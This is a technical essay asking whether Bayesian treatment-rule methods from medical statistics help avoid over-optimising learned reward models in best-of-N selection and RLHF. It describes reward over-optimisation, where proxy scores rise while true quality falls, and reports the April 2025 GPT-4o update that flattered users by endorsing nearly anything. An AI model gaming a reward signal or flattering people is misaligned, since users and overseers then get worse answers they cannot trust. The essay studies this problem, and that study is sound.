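# Do Bayesian treatment rules show how to avoid over-optimising a learned reward model?

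## Background: choosing with an uncertain model of outcomes

An individualized treatment rule assigns a treatment to each patient based on that patient's characteristics. To build one, a statistician fits a model of outcomes to the records of earlier patients, and the doctor then gives each new patient the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Some AI systems choose their answers in much the same way. The system drafts, say, 500 answers to a prompt and returns the one that gets the highest score from a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI preferences to give each response a numerical score. Both the outcome model and the reward model are fitted to limited data and are wrong in places that nobody has located.

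Statisticians have a well-developed procedure for choosing treatments when outcomes are uncertain. A Bayesian treatment rule gives each patient the option with the highest expected outcome, averaged over the uncertainty about the outcome model that remains after seeing the data. It also quantifies the uncertainty in the value of the whole policy. Engineers who select answers with reward models face a well-documented problem. If they select strongly enough for high scores, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The question is whether Bayesian treatment rules can solve this problem.

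### The posterior rule and the plug-in rule

Let x be the case at hand (a patient's characteristics, or a prompt), a an option (a treatment, or a response), and f the unknown function that links the two to an outcome. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible functions f, fixed before anyone looks at the data D. The posterior is the prior after Bayes' theorem reweights each candidate function by the probability of the data under that function, so p(f | D) is proportional to p(D | f) p(f). Utility is a number for how good a result is, and u(x, a, f) is the expected utility of option a in case x if f is the true function.

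Posterior expected utility is the utility of an action averaged over everything the posterior still considers possible. The Bayesian rule picks the option that has most of it:

$$a_{\text{post}}(x) = \arg\max_a \int u(x, a, f)\, p(f \mid D)\, df$$

A plug-in rule estimates the unknown function once, as $\hat f$, and then acts as if the estimate were the truth:

$$a_{\text{plug}}(x) = \arg\max_a u(x, a, \hat f)$$

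Suppose the data leave two plausible hypotheses about a drug. With posterior probability 0.75 it works in 80% of patients like this one, and with probability 0.25 it works in only 40%. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the posterior expected utility of the drug is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A plug-in rule that uses only the more probable hypothesis gives 0.8 instead.

Logan, Sparapani and colleagues (2017), in *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments*, apply the posterior rule to outcomes that are either good or bad. Their utility is the outcome itself, so the rule picks the treatment with the highest predicted probability of success. They illustrate it with the choice of preparatory regimen for patients about to receive a blood stem cell transplant. The plug-in rule also has theoretical support. According to Logan and colleagues, Qian and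 Murphy showed that if an outcome model's prediction error is small, the value of the resulting rule (the average outcome if everyone were treated according to it) is only slightly below the best possible. Much of the work on treatment rules has therefore gone into better prediction.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers train a reward model as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. People then compare or rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. Finally, the developers optimise the policy against the reward model. The policy is the language model regarded as a probability distribution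 over responses to each prompt.

The annotators supply comparisons, and the reward model has to supply scores. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and makes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

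Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the other.

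Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to every score does not change the result. A doctor can interpret a predicted success rate of 70% on its own, but a reward of 17 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt. That single number must also represent everything people care about in an answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes written criteria as an alternative, argues that this compression can hide which criterion drove a judgement and can make over-optimisation worse.

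This kind of training produces a single reward function, and choosing the response it scores highest is the plug-in rule. The posterior rule requires a distribution over reward functions. In practice, people usually approximate that distribution, for example with an ensemble of reward models whose scores they average.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simpler method is best-of-N: sample N responses and return the one with the highest reward-model score. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) counts it among the most widely used ways of spending extra computation when a model answers. The method leaves the language model itself unchanged, but it does change the distribution of answers that users see. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, here the original model:

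$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of π from the reference policy is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. For best-of-N, the formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for 500 drafts. Doubling the number of drafts adds only about 0.7 nats. Each extra draft adds a chance of finding a better answer, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates.

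The other method changes the language model's weights by reinforcement learning. Left to itself, the training would pile all the probability onto whatever the reward model scores highest, so developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost with coefficient β for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

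This problem has an exact solution. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the method, derives it step by step, and the argument is short. Put both terms under one expectation, which gives the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Next, write r as β log exp(r/β) and merge the logarithms. The objective becomes −β times the KL divergence between π and a new distribution π*, plus a term that does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself:

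$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy reweights each response in the reference policy by the exponential of its score divided by β. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores two points higher, it becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.5.

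The exponential boosts a response as much for an error in its score as for real quality. If the reward model overrates a response by two points, that response gets the same 55-fold boost as one that really is two points better. A larger β shrinks both boosts equally, and the formula doesn't account for how well supported each score is.

### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation is selection or training that keeps raising the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen it before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because doing so takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the gold reward, a trusted measure that stands in for true quality in an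 experiment.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies for the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy, without using the gold score, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with both models.

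The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and turned down. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the team found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β′ sets how fast further optimisation reduces that gain (the prime distinguishes it from the KL coefficient; each method has its own pair of values). For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/2β′, and beyond that point more drafts make the chosen answer worse. The team settled on the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment out to N = 60,000, so the curve beyond N = 1,000 was a prediction. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores. With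 fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

In these runs, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to training settings. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert still calls it the main tool in practice.

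Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold reward by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points. This gain is always positive, so noise of this sort cannot explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. They attribute most of the fall to optimisation moving the responses away from those the proxy was trained on, which weakens the link between proxy and gold. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately. It matters here because averaging over a posterior clearly helps with noise, but it is much less clear how it helps with responses unlike anything in the data.

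Lambert makes a different distinction, between over-optimisation and overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out examples of its own task, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more reward on both old and new prompts, and the problem is what the reward measures. The two accounts are compatible, because a reward model can pass validation on ordinary responses and still fail on the unusual ones that hard optimisation finds.

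As its inventors point out, the design uses a gold model in place of a person, so it cannot measure any gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Researchers still use the set-up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) scaled it up to a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and fitted a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL distance.

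The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 is an example with real users. OpenAI withdrew it three days later, after the model began endorsing nearly anything people told it. According to Lambert's summary of the company's post-mortem, the update added a reward signal trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. The new version had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it.

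Developers have since grown warier of learned scores. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, uses a learned score only in the last of its eight training stages, for open-ended quality that no automatic check can verify. That stage comes last to limit the time the policy has to game the score. DeepSeek went further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaced reward models that output only a score with a language model that judges responses against written rubrics.

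### Three views

There are three competing answers to the opening question. The first is that choosing by posterior expected reward is enough. On this view, averaging over the posterior already discounts poorly supported scores and so corrects the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. The second is that averaging gives too little protection when a system searches through many candidates, so the system also needs pessimism, in the form of a lower bound or penalised score that counts uncertainty against a response. The third and most sceptical is that neither method corrects the most important errors, because neither the average nor the spread reveals a mistake that every plausible reward model shares.

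## How a Bayesian treatment rule chooses and reports its value

The three views disagree about how much protection the posterior rule gives, so this section explains what the rule computes. Logan and colleagues (2017 preprint; published in *Statistical Methods in Medical Research*, April 2019) work with two treatments and code a good outcome as Y = 1 and a bad one as Y = 0.

### The outcome model

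A regression tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions (over 60 or not, matched donor or not) and attaches a number to each final group. One tree makes a crude model. Logan and colleagues use Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that adds up the numbers from many small trees, typically about 200:

$$f(x, a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x, a;\, T_j, M_j)$$

T_j is the set of questions in tree j, and M_j is the set of numbers at its ends. The treatment a is an input alongside the patient's characteristics x, so a tree can split on treatment and then on age. This lets the sum represent a drug that works better in younger patients, without anyone having to specify the interaction in advance. The standard normal distribution function Φ turns the sum into a probability of success, Φ(μ₀ + f(x, a)). If the constant μ₀ is zero, a sum of 0 means a 50% chance of success and a sum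 of 1 means 84%.

The prior favours small trees with small leaf values. A branch at depth d splits with probability α(1 + d)^(−γ). *Estimating Bayesian Optimal Treatment Regimes for Dichotomous Outcomes using Observational Data* (Klausch, van de Ven and colleagues, 2018) fits the same kind of model with the recommended defaults, α = 0.95 and γ = 2. With these values, the top of a tree splits with probability 0.95, a branch one level down with probability 0.24, and a branch two levels down with probability 0.11.

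The numbers at the ends of the trees have a normal prior centred on zero, with variance τ²/m, so f(x, a) has prior variance τ² for every patient and treatment. Logan and colleagues set τ to 1.5, which puts f between −3 and 3 with 95% probability and allows almost any success rate. But one tree out of 200 typically moves the sum by only about 0.1, so the model predicts a large difference between treatments only when many trees shift it in the same direction. With little data they don't, and the estimated difference tends to be closer to zero than the true one. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The prior pulls an estimate towards the prior mean, and the pull is stronger when the estimate is noisier.

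No simple formula gives the posterior over sets of trees, so Logan and colleagues sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the trees and, in the long run, visits each possible set in proportion to its posterior probability. Each recorded draw is a complete set of trees, which defines a function f_d, a hypothesis about how every kind of patient would fare under either treatment. In their simulations, Klausch and colleagues kept 5,000 draws per data set after discarding the first 1,000.

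### The choice

For a new patient, each draw f_d gives a probability of success under each treatment. Averaging over the D draws gives the predictive probability of success, and the rule takes the treatment with the larger average:

$$\bar p(x, a) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(Y = 1 \mid x, a, f_d), \qquad g(x) = \arg\max_a \bar p(x, a)$$

The second formula does not account for how much the draws vary. If treatment A's draws vary widely but average 0.70, and treatment B's draws all equal 0.69, the rule picks A.

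Other Bayesian treatment rules minimise posterior expected loss. This gives the rule above when the loss is minus the outcome, but other losses can give other choices. *Network Meta Analysis of Mean Survival* (2025), on combining trials that compare different treatments, compares two losses. Regret loss is the survival a patient gives up by not getting the best treatment, and minimising expected regret selects the treatment with the largest posterior mean. A 0–1 loss counts only whether the choice was wrong, and minimising its expected value selects the treatment that is most probably best.

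Suppose the posterior gives a 60% chance that a new drug raises survival by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance that it lowers survival by 10 points. The drug is probably better, so a rule that minimises expected 0–1 loss chooses it. But its mean effect is −2.8 points, so a rule that minimises expected regret chooses the old treatment.

Klausch and colleagues account for side effects in the loss. They study patients with a type of throat cancer who can have radiotherapy alone or with toxic chemotherapy, and their loss counts chemotherapy that makes no difference to survival as an error. The resulting rule assigns chemotherapy about 75% less often than doctors had, with the same average three-year survival. The success-maximising rule is the special case in which unnecessary chemotherapy has zero loss and the two kinds of avoidable death have equal loss.

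A rule's choice can also depend on the scale on which it averages. *Bayesian Index Models for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Park, Wu and colleagues, 2022) averages the log-odds of a binary outcome instead of its probability. Suppose one treatment is known to work in 50% of patients, while another has an 80% chance of working in 70% of patients and a 20% chance of working in 1%. The uncertain treatment has the higher average probability of success, about 0.56 against 0.50. But its average log-odds are lower, about −0.24 against 0, because a 1% success rate has very low log-odds. The paper's criterion would therefore select the treatment known to work in 50% of patients.

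Reward models have the same issue. The difference between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, so an ensemble that averages scores can rank them differently from one that averages win probabilities.

Sometimes the utility matters far more than the statistical method. In *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial*, Xu, Wood and colleagues (2020) asked whether each of 20,574 male blood donors in England should give blood every 8, 10 or 12 weeks. Five methods, including Logan and colleagues' rule, gave fairly similar answers. They assigned nearly every donor to 8 weeks when the aim was to collect the most blood, and to 12 weeks when it was to avoid turning donors away for low haemoglobin. Recommendations differed between donors only when the utility combined the two aims, and those differences depended heavily on the relative weight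 given to each aim.

Posterior averaging also extends to treatment in stages. *Bayesian Machine Learning for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Ordinal Outcomes* (Wang, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2025) follows a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2018, which starts at the last decision and works backwards. At the first stage, the best second-stage treatment is uncertain, and so is how patients who received a different treatment would have done on the best one, so the method averages over both unknowns. *Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcomes* (Li, Logan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to survival times that are only partly observed.

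### Two values from the same draws

Once the rule g is fixed, the draws also show how well it might do. If f were the true function, the rule's value would be its average success probability over the patient population:

$$V(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,p(Y = 1 \mid X, g(X), f)\,\big]$$

Computing the rule's value V(g, f_d) for each of the D draws f_d gives D samples from the posterior distribution of that value. Each value is an average, usually over the patients in the data set. The calculation works for any rule, including "give everyone treatment A", so a hospital can compare an individualized rule with its current practice.

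The same approach gives a posterior for any other quantity that f determines. *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (2026) applies it to measures of how well a prespecified score predicts who will benefit from treatment. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Rockwell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a related tree model to split the difference in value between two prespecified rules into two parts. One part works through a chosen intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, and the other does not.

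Logan and colleagues also report the value of the optimal rule, the one that an agent who knew f would follow. For each draw, they give every patient the treatment that is best under that draw and average the results:

$$V^*(f_d) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_a\, p(Y = 1 \mid X, a, f_d)\Big]$$

A small example with two patients, treatments A and B, and three equally weighted draws shows the arithmetic.

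| Draw | Patient 1 on A | Patient 1 on B | Patient 2 on A | Patient 2 on B | Value of chosen rule | Value of optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| f₂ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| f₃ | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.675 |

Based on the means in the bottom row, the chosen rule gives A to patient 1 and B to patient 2. That is also the best assignment under f₁ and f₃. Under f₂ it gives both patients the worse treatment, and an agent who knew that f₂ was true would swap them, raising the average from 0.55 to 0.625. The chosen rule must give each patient the same treatment in every draw, while the optimal rule can change with the draw. So the optimal rule's value is at least as high in every draw, and its average over the draws is higher whenever a patient's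 best treatment depends on which draw is true.

Decision theorists call the difference between the two averages, here 0.025, the expected value of perfect information. It is how much better patients would do on average if someone knew the true f before treating them. If the posterior is sound, a small difference means that further research would improve the choices very little.

### What the simulations tested

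To avoid seeming to pick test cases that suited BART, Logan and colleagues took 15 simulated settings from two earlier papers that had proposed rival methods. They added versions of eight of these with the interaction between treatment and patient characteristics cut to a quarter, to make the methods easier to tell apart. In each setting, they trained every method on 500 simulated patients and applied the resulting rule to a fixed test set of 2,000 others. Because they knew the true model, they could compute the rule's real value as a fraction of the best possible. They repeated this with 50 training sets and averaged the results.

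Logan and colleagues compared BART with random forests, a boosting method, and two methods that weight patients by their outcomes, OWL and ROWSI. When they tuned BART's settings by cross-validation, its rule performed best or nearly best in every scenario. With default settings, it performed about as well as the other methods.

Xu and colleagues later ran a larger test with three treatments, 20,000 training patients and 100 repetitions. BART's rule did best in four of their six settings. In the hardest setting, it chose the wrong treatment for 19% of patients, compared with 56–57% for the four non-Bayesian methods. It did slightly worse than three of those methods where the true interactions were linear. Where one treatment was best for everyone, every method chose the right treatment for every patient. BART took about 200 seconds per run, and the others took less than 20.

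These results are good for BART, but they compare one family of models with another. Xu and colleagues attribute BART's lead in the nonlinear settings to its flexibility. The random forest in Logan and colleagues' benchmark also averages over many trees, but without a posterior. Isolating the effect of posterior averaging would require fitting a single BART model and comparing the posterior and plug-in rules derived from it. Neither team did this, so their simulations can't show whether averaging over a posterior is better than acting on a good point estimate.

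Logan and colleagues did test the reported uncertainty directly. They simulated 400 data sets and counted how often the 95% credible interval for the optimal rule's value, the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of its posterior, contained the true value. With 500 patients it did so 90% of the time, and with 5,000 patients 95% of the time. They blame the shortfall on shrinkage. With two treatments, the larger of the two success probabilities equals their average plus half the absolute difference between them:

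$$\max(p_A, p_B) = \frac{p_A + p_B}{2} + \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{2}$$

A prior that pulls the estimated difference towards zero therefore also lowers the estimated value of choosing well, though this effect weakens with more data. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) offers a more direct remedy, a tree model that shrinks variation in the treatment effect separately from the rest of the prediction, so the analyst can control how strongly each is shrunk.

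Logan and colleagues report coverage for the optimal rule but not for the value of the rule they would actually use. Klausch and colleagues warn that picking the option with the better posterior mean can make the estimate of that value too optimistic.

### The transplant example

The real data come from 3,802 patients who received a blood stem cell transplant between 2011 and 2013 after a milder than usual preparatory regimen. The regimen combined fludarabine with either melphalan or busulfan. The outcome is survival at one year, and the model uses age, disease, remission status, donor match, other illnesses and about a dozen further factors.

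| Rule | Posterior mean one-year survival |
|---|---|
| Busulfan for everyone | 0.651 |
| Melphalan for everyone | 0.667 |
| Chosen rule | 0.677 |
| Optimal rule | 0.682 |

The individualized rule raises survival by one percentage point compared with giving everyone melphalan, or about ten more survivors per thousand patients. Perfect knowledge of f would add another half a point. Based on the posterior for the difference between rules, the individualized rule very probably beats both fixed regimens.

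A doctor can't read a rule off 200 trees and thousands of draws, so Logan and colleagues took each patient's posterior mean difference in survival between the regimens and fitted one ordinary tree to those differences. They added variables until the fit stopped improving noticeably. The final tree accounts for 97% of the variation, and its first split alone gives every patient the same treatment as the full rule, with busulfan for non-Hodgkin lymphoma and melphalan for every other disease.

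The lymphoma patients do about 5 points better on busulfan, and the others about 3 points better on melphalan. The rule gives busulfan to roughly 800 of the 3,802 patients. Their 5-point gain, averaged over all patients, accounts for the one point by which the rule beats giving everyone melphalan. The later splits change only the size of the benefit from melphalan, which is about 5 points for patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and about 1 point for those with the remaining diseases.

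A rule this simple provides little evidence for posterior averaging. A decent plug-in estimate would probably have led to the same choice where the difference is 5 points. It could have led to a different choice where the difference is 1 point, but then the choice matters little.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The patients' doctors chose their regimens, so reading these differences as treatment effects requires two assumptions. One is overlap, which means that every option had a real chance of being tried for every kind of case in the data. Logan and colleagues define their patient population to meet this condition, including only patients whose probability of getting each treatment is strictly between 0 and 1. Overlap looks plausible in the transplant data because the two regimens were well balanced across the recorded factors. Without overlap, the trees still return a prediction,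 but it comes from the prior and from other kinds of patients. In one of Klausch and colleagues' simulations, the intervals widened where selective treatment had left few cases. Overlap is much harder to achieve when the options are all the responses a language model could write.

The other assumption is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared on either one. Randomisation ensures this in a trial, but nothing guarantees it in a patient registry. Later data do support the lymphoma split. According to the NHS's summary of *Association of Reduced-Intensity Conditioning Regimens With Overall Survival*, a cohort study of 1,823 lymphoma patients in *JAMA Oncology*, mortality was higher with melphalan than with busulfan (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% interval 1.13 to 1.59).

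But that study was observational too, and the same bias could affect both. If doctors tended to give melphalan to lymphoma patients who were sicker in ways nobody recorded, the model would attribute their extra deaths to the drug. Nearly every draw f_d would contain the same mistake, so the posterior could be narrow and still wrong.

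## When the posterior rule and the plug-in rule choose differently

For one common kind of utility, the posterior rule and the plug-in rule have to agree, whatever the data look like.

### When the two rules must agree

Suppose the utility of an option is a linear function of an unknown quantity θ, so that u(x, a, θ) = c(x, a) + k(x, a)θ, with c and k known. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

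$$\mathbb{E}[u(x, a, \theta) \mid D] = c(x, a) + k(x, a)\,\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid D] = u\big(x, a, \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid D]\big)$$

The left side is posterior expected utility, and the right side is what a plug-in rule computes if its estimate of θ is the posterior mean. The two sides are equal for each option, so both rules pick the same option, and the spread of the posterior does not affect the choice.

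This applies to the most obvious way to use an uncertain reward model. If the utility of a response is its reward, then its posterior expected reward is its average score across the ensemble, r̄(x, y), which is itself a single reward function. Best-of-N would return the same responses if the ensemble were replaced by one network trained to reproduce r̄ exactly. The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose objective is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy is the exponential formula from the background section with r̄ in place of r. Averaging can therefore protect against over-optimisation here only because r̄ is a better estimate than one model's score, if it protects at all.

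The posterior rule may well be better than the usual plug-in rule, because the usual plug-in estimate is not a posterior mean. Developers normally fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. If drug A cured 80 of 100 patients and drug B cured the only patient who took it, the maximum-likelihood cure rates are 0.80 and 1.00, so the plug-in rule picks B. With a uniform prior on each cure rate, the posterior mean after s cures in n patients is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.79 for A and 0.67 for B, so the posterior rule picks A. But a plug-in rule that used these posterior means as its estimates would also pick A. The choice changes because the prior shrinks the estimates toward 0.5, which happens before any averaging of utility.

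### Curved utility

The rules can also part when utility is curved in the unknown quantity, even if the plug-in estimate is the posterior mean. The probit model that Logan and colleagues used has this property. A patient recovers if a latent score θ plus standard normal noise is above zero, which has probability Φ(θ) when θ is known. If the posterior for θ is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then score plus noise is normal with mean m and variance 1 + s². The two rules therefore use different success rates:

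$$\text{plug-in: } \Phi(m) \qquad\qquad \text{posterior: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}\right)$$

| Treatment | Mean latent score | Standard deviation | Plug-in success rate | Posterior success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good prospects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| B, good prospects | 0.6 | 1 | 0.726 | 0.664 |
| A, poor prospects | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| B, poor prospects | −0.6 | 1 | 0.274 | 0.336 |

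With good prospects, the plug-in rule picks B, but the posterior rule switches to A, the treatment with the better-known effect, once B's standard deviation passes about 0.67. With poor prospects, the plug-in rule picks A and the posterior rule picks B, the more uncertain treatment.

Dividing m by a number greater than one moves the success rate towards one half, which lowers it for a promising treatment and raises it for an unpromising one. Φ is concave (bending downwards) above zero and convex (bending upwards) below it. Uncertainty lowers an option's posterior average utility where utility is concave and raises it where utility is convex, so posterior averaging is not conservative in general.

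Even where averaging makes the posterior rule more cautious, the effect is limited. However large s becomes, a treatment with a positive mean score has a posterior success rate above 0.5, so the rule can never rank it below a treatment known to work in 49% of patients.

The Bradley-Terry curve has the same S shape. If a developer defines utility as the probability that a response beats some reference answer, averaging will lower the value of uncertain responses that look likely to win and raise the value of uncertain ones that look likely to lose. The top candidates in best-of-N will mostly look likely to win, so averaging should usually make selection more cautious. This effect depends on the developer's choice of utility and disappears if utility is the raw score.

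### Smooth utility and large samples

Curvature matters less as data accumulate. With 100 times as much data, B's standard deviation would fall from 1 to about 0.1. If its mean score stayed at 0.6, its posterior success rate would be 0.725, and both rules would pick B.

Hirano and Porter gave a general version of this argument in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (2009). If one treatment is better by a fixed margin, any sensible rule eventually chooses it, so the rules can't be distinguished in the limit. They therefore studied a sequence of problems that get harder as the sample grows. With n observations the true parameter is θ₀ + h/√n, so the gap between treatments shrinks as fast as the sampling error. They judged each rule by its regret, the welfare lost by not choosing the best treatment, averaged over the possible values of h. According to the summary in Sunada and Izumi's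 *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules Under Capacity Constraints* (2025), a plug-in rule is optimal by this standard when utility is smooth and the estimator is efficient. Maximum-likelihood estimates and posterior means are both typically efficient.

The linear case explains why. Near θ₀, a smooth utility w looks almost straight:

$$w\!\left(\theta_0 + \frac{h}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = w(\theta_0) + \frac{w'(\theta_0)\,h}{\sqrt{n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

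The difference between the treatments is of order 1/√n, while the curvature contributes a term of order 1/n. With enough data, the curvature is too small to change the choice, so the equivalence result applies again.

### Kinks that more data does not smooth out

This argument fails for utilities with a kink, because a kink looks just as sharp at any magnification. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) shows that kinks are common when the data can only bound a treatment's effect, however large the sample.

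Christensen and colleagues consider a planner deciding whether to offer job training to young men in Germany in 2010, using evidence from 14 randomised trials in other populations. They assume that the effect in Germany, θ, differs from the effect in any given trial by at most a constant times the distance between the two populations in age, sex, unemployment and a few other characteristics. Each trial therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on θ. The tightest bounds are b_L, the largest of the 14 lower bounds, and b_U, the smallest of the 14 upper bounds.

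When the bounds on θ lie on either side of zero, the largest regret from offering training is −b_L, at θ = b_L, and the largest regret from withholding it is b_U, at θ = b_U. Offering training therefore has the smaller worst-case regret if b_L + b_U is positive. The planner has only estimates of the trial effects. The plug-in rule computes b_L + b_U from those estimates, while the posterior rule averages b_L + b_U over the posterior for the trial effects.

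The two rules disagree for young men. The highest lower bound, −0.319, comes from a US trial, and the next highest, −0.330, comes from a Brazilian one. The gap of about 0.011 is small compared with the trials' average standard error of 0.034, so either trial could have the higher true value. The expected maximum of two uncertain numbers is larger than the maximum of their expected values. If both trials had the average standard error, the expected lower bound would be about −0.305 instead of −0.319. The upper bound shifts less because it comes from a Colombian trial whose value is further from those of the other trials. The sum of the two bounds is negative under the plug-in rule but positive when averaged over the posterior, so the plug-in rule withholds the training and the posterior rule offers it. For young women, the leading trials are better separated and both rules offer the training.

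Christensen and colleagues prove that the posterior rule is optimal in large samples under their criterion, for any smooth prior that rules nothing out. They also prove that, apart from certain ties, any rule that behaves differently in the limit does worse. The plug-in rule behaves differently wherever two bounds are as close as the US and Brazilian ones, and a larger sample does not fix this. Averaging over bootstrap estimates, obtained by resampling the data, works as well as averaging over a posterior.

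The job-training case is only an illustration. To stop the bounds from contradicting one another, the team had to make the constant ten times as large as in the study that supplied the example. Their rule also uses posterior expected utility only in part. It averages over the trial effects but assumes the worst about where θ lies between the bounds, because data never update a prior within the bounds and a fully Bayesian choice would always depend on that prior. The same problem arises for a reward model's scores on kinds of response that the preference data don't cover.

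### A limited number of places

Sunada and Izumi extend these results to a planner who can treat only a fixed share of people, as with school vouchers. The planner can't decide each case separately, because giving one child a voucher leaves fewer for the others. The natural plug-in rule ranks people by estimated benefit and gives them vouchers in that order until none are left.

The proof recasts the task as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the best way to match the distribution of people to the fixed stock of treatments. Every candidate solution then respects the quota. Both rules are optimal in large samples if utility is smooth. If utility has a kink, the posterior rule is still optimal but the plug-in rule generally is not. The paper's kink comes from a planner who worries that the people to be treated differ slightly from those in the study, and so marks every predicted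 outcome down by a safety margin, but never below the worst possible outcome. The kink is at that floor.

Sunada and Izumi's simulation derives both rules from a single fitted model, a comparison missing from Logan and colleagues' benchmark. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a flat prior and therefore no shrinkage, so any difference between the rules comes from averaging alone. With 200 observations, the posterior rule had clearly lower average regret under both the smooth and the kinked utility. With 500, the gap narrowed under the smooth utility, while the posterior rule still had lower average regret under the kinked one. On data from a Colombian voucher programme, the two rules produced identical allocations under the smooth utility and different allocations under the kinked one.

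This is good evidence that averaging alone can help in small samples, although the simulation used a correct model with only a handful of parameters.

### Many options with noisy estimates

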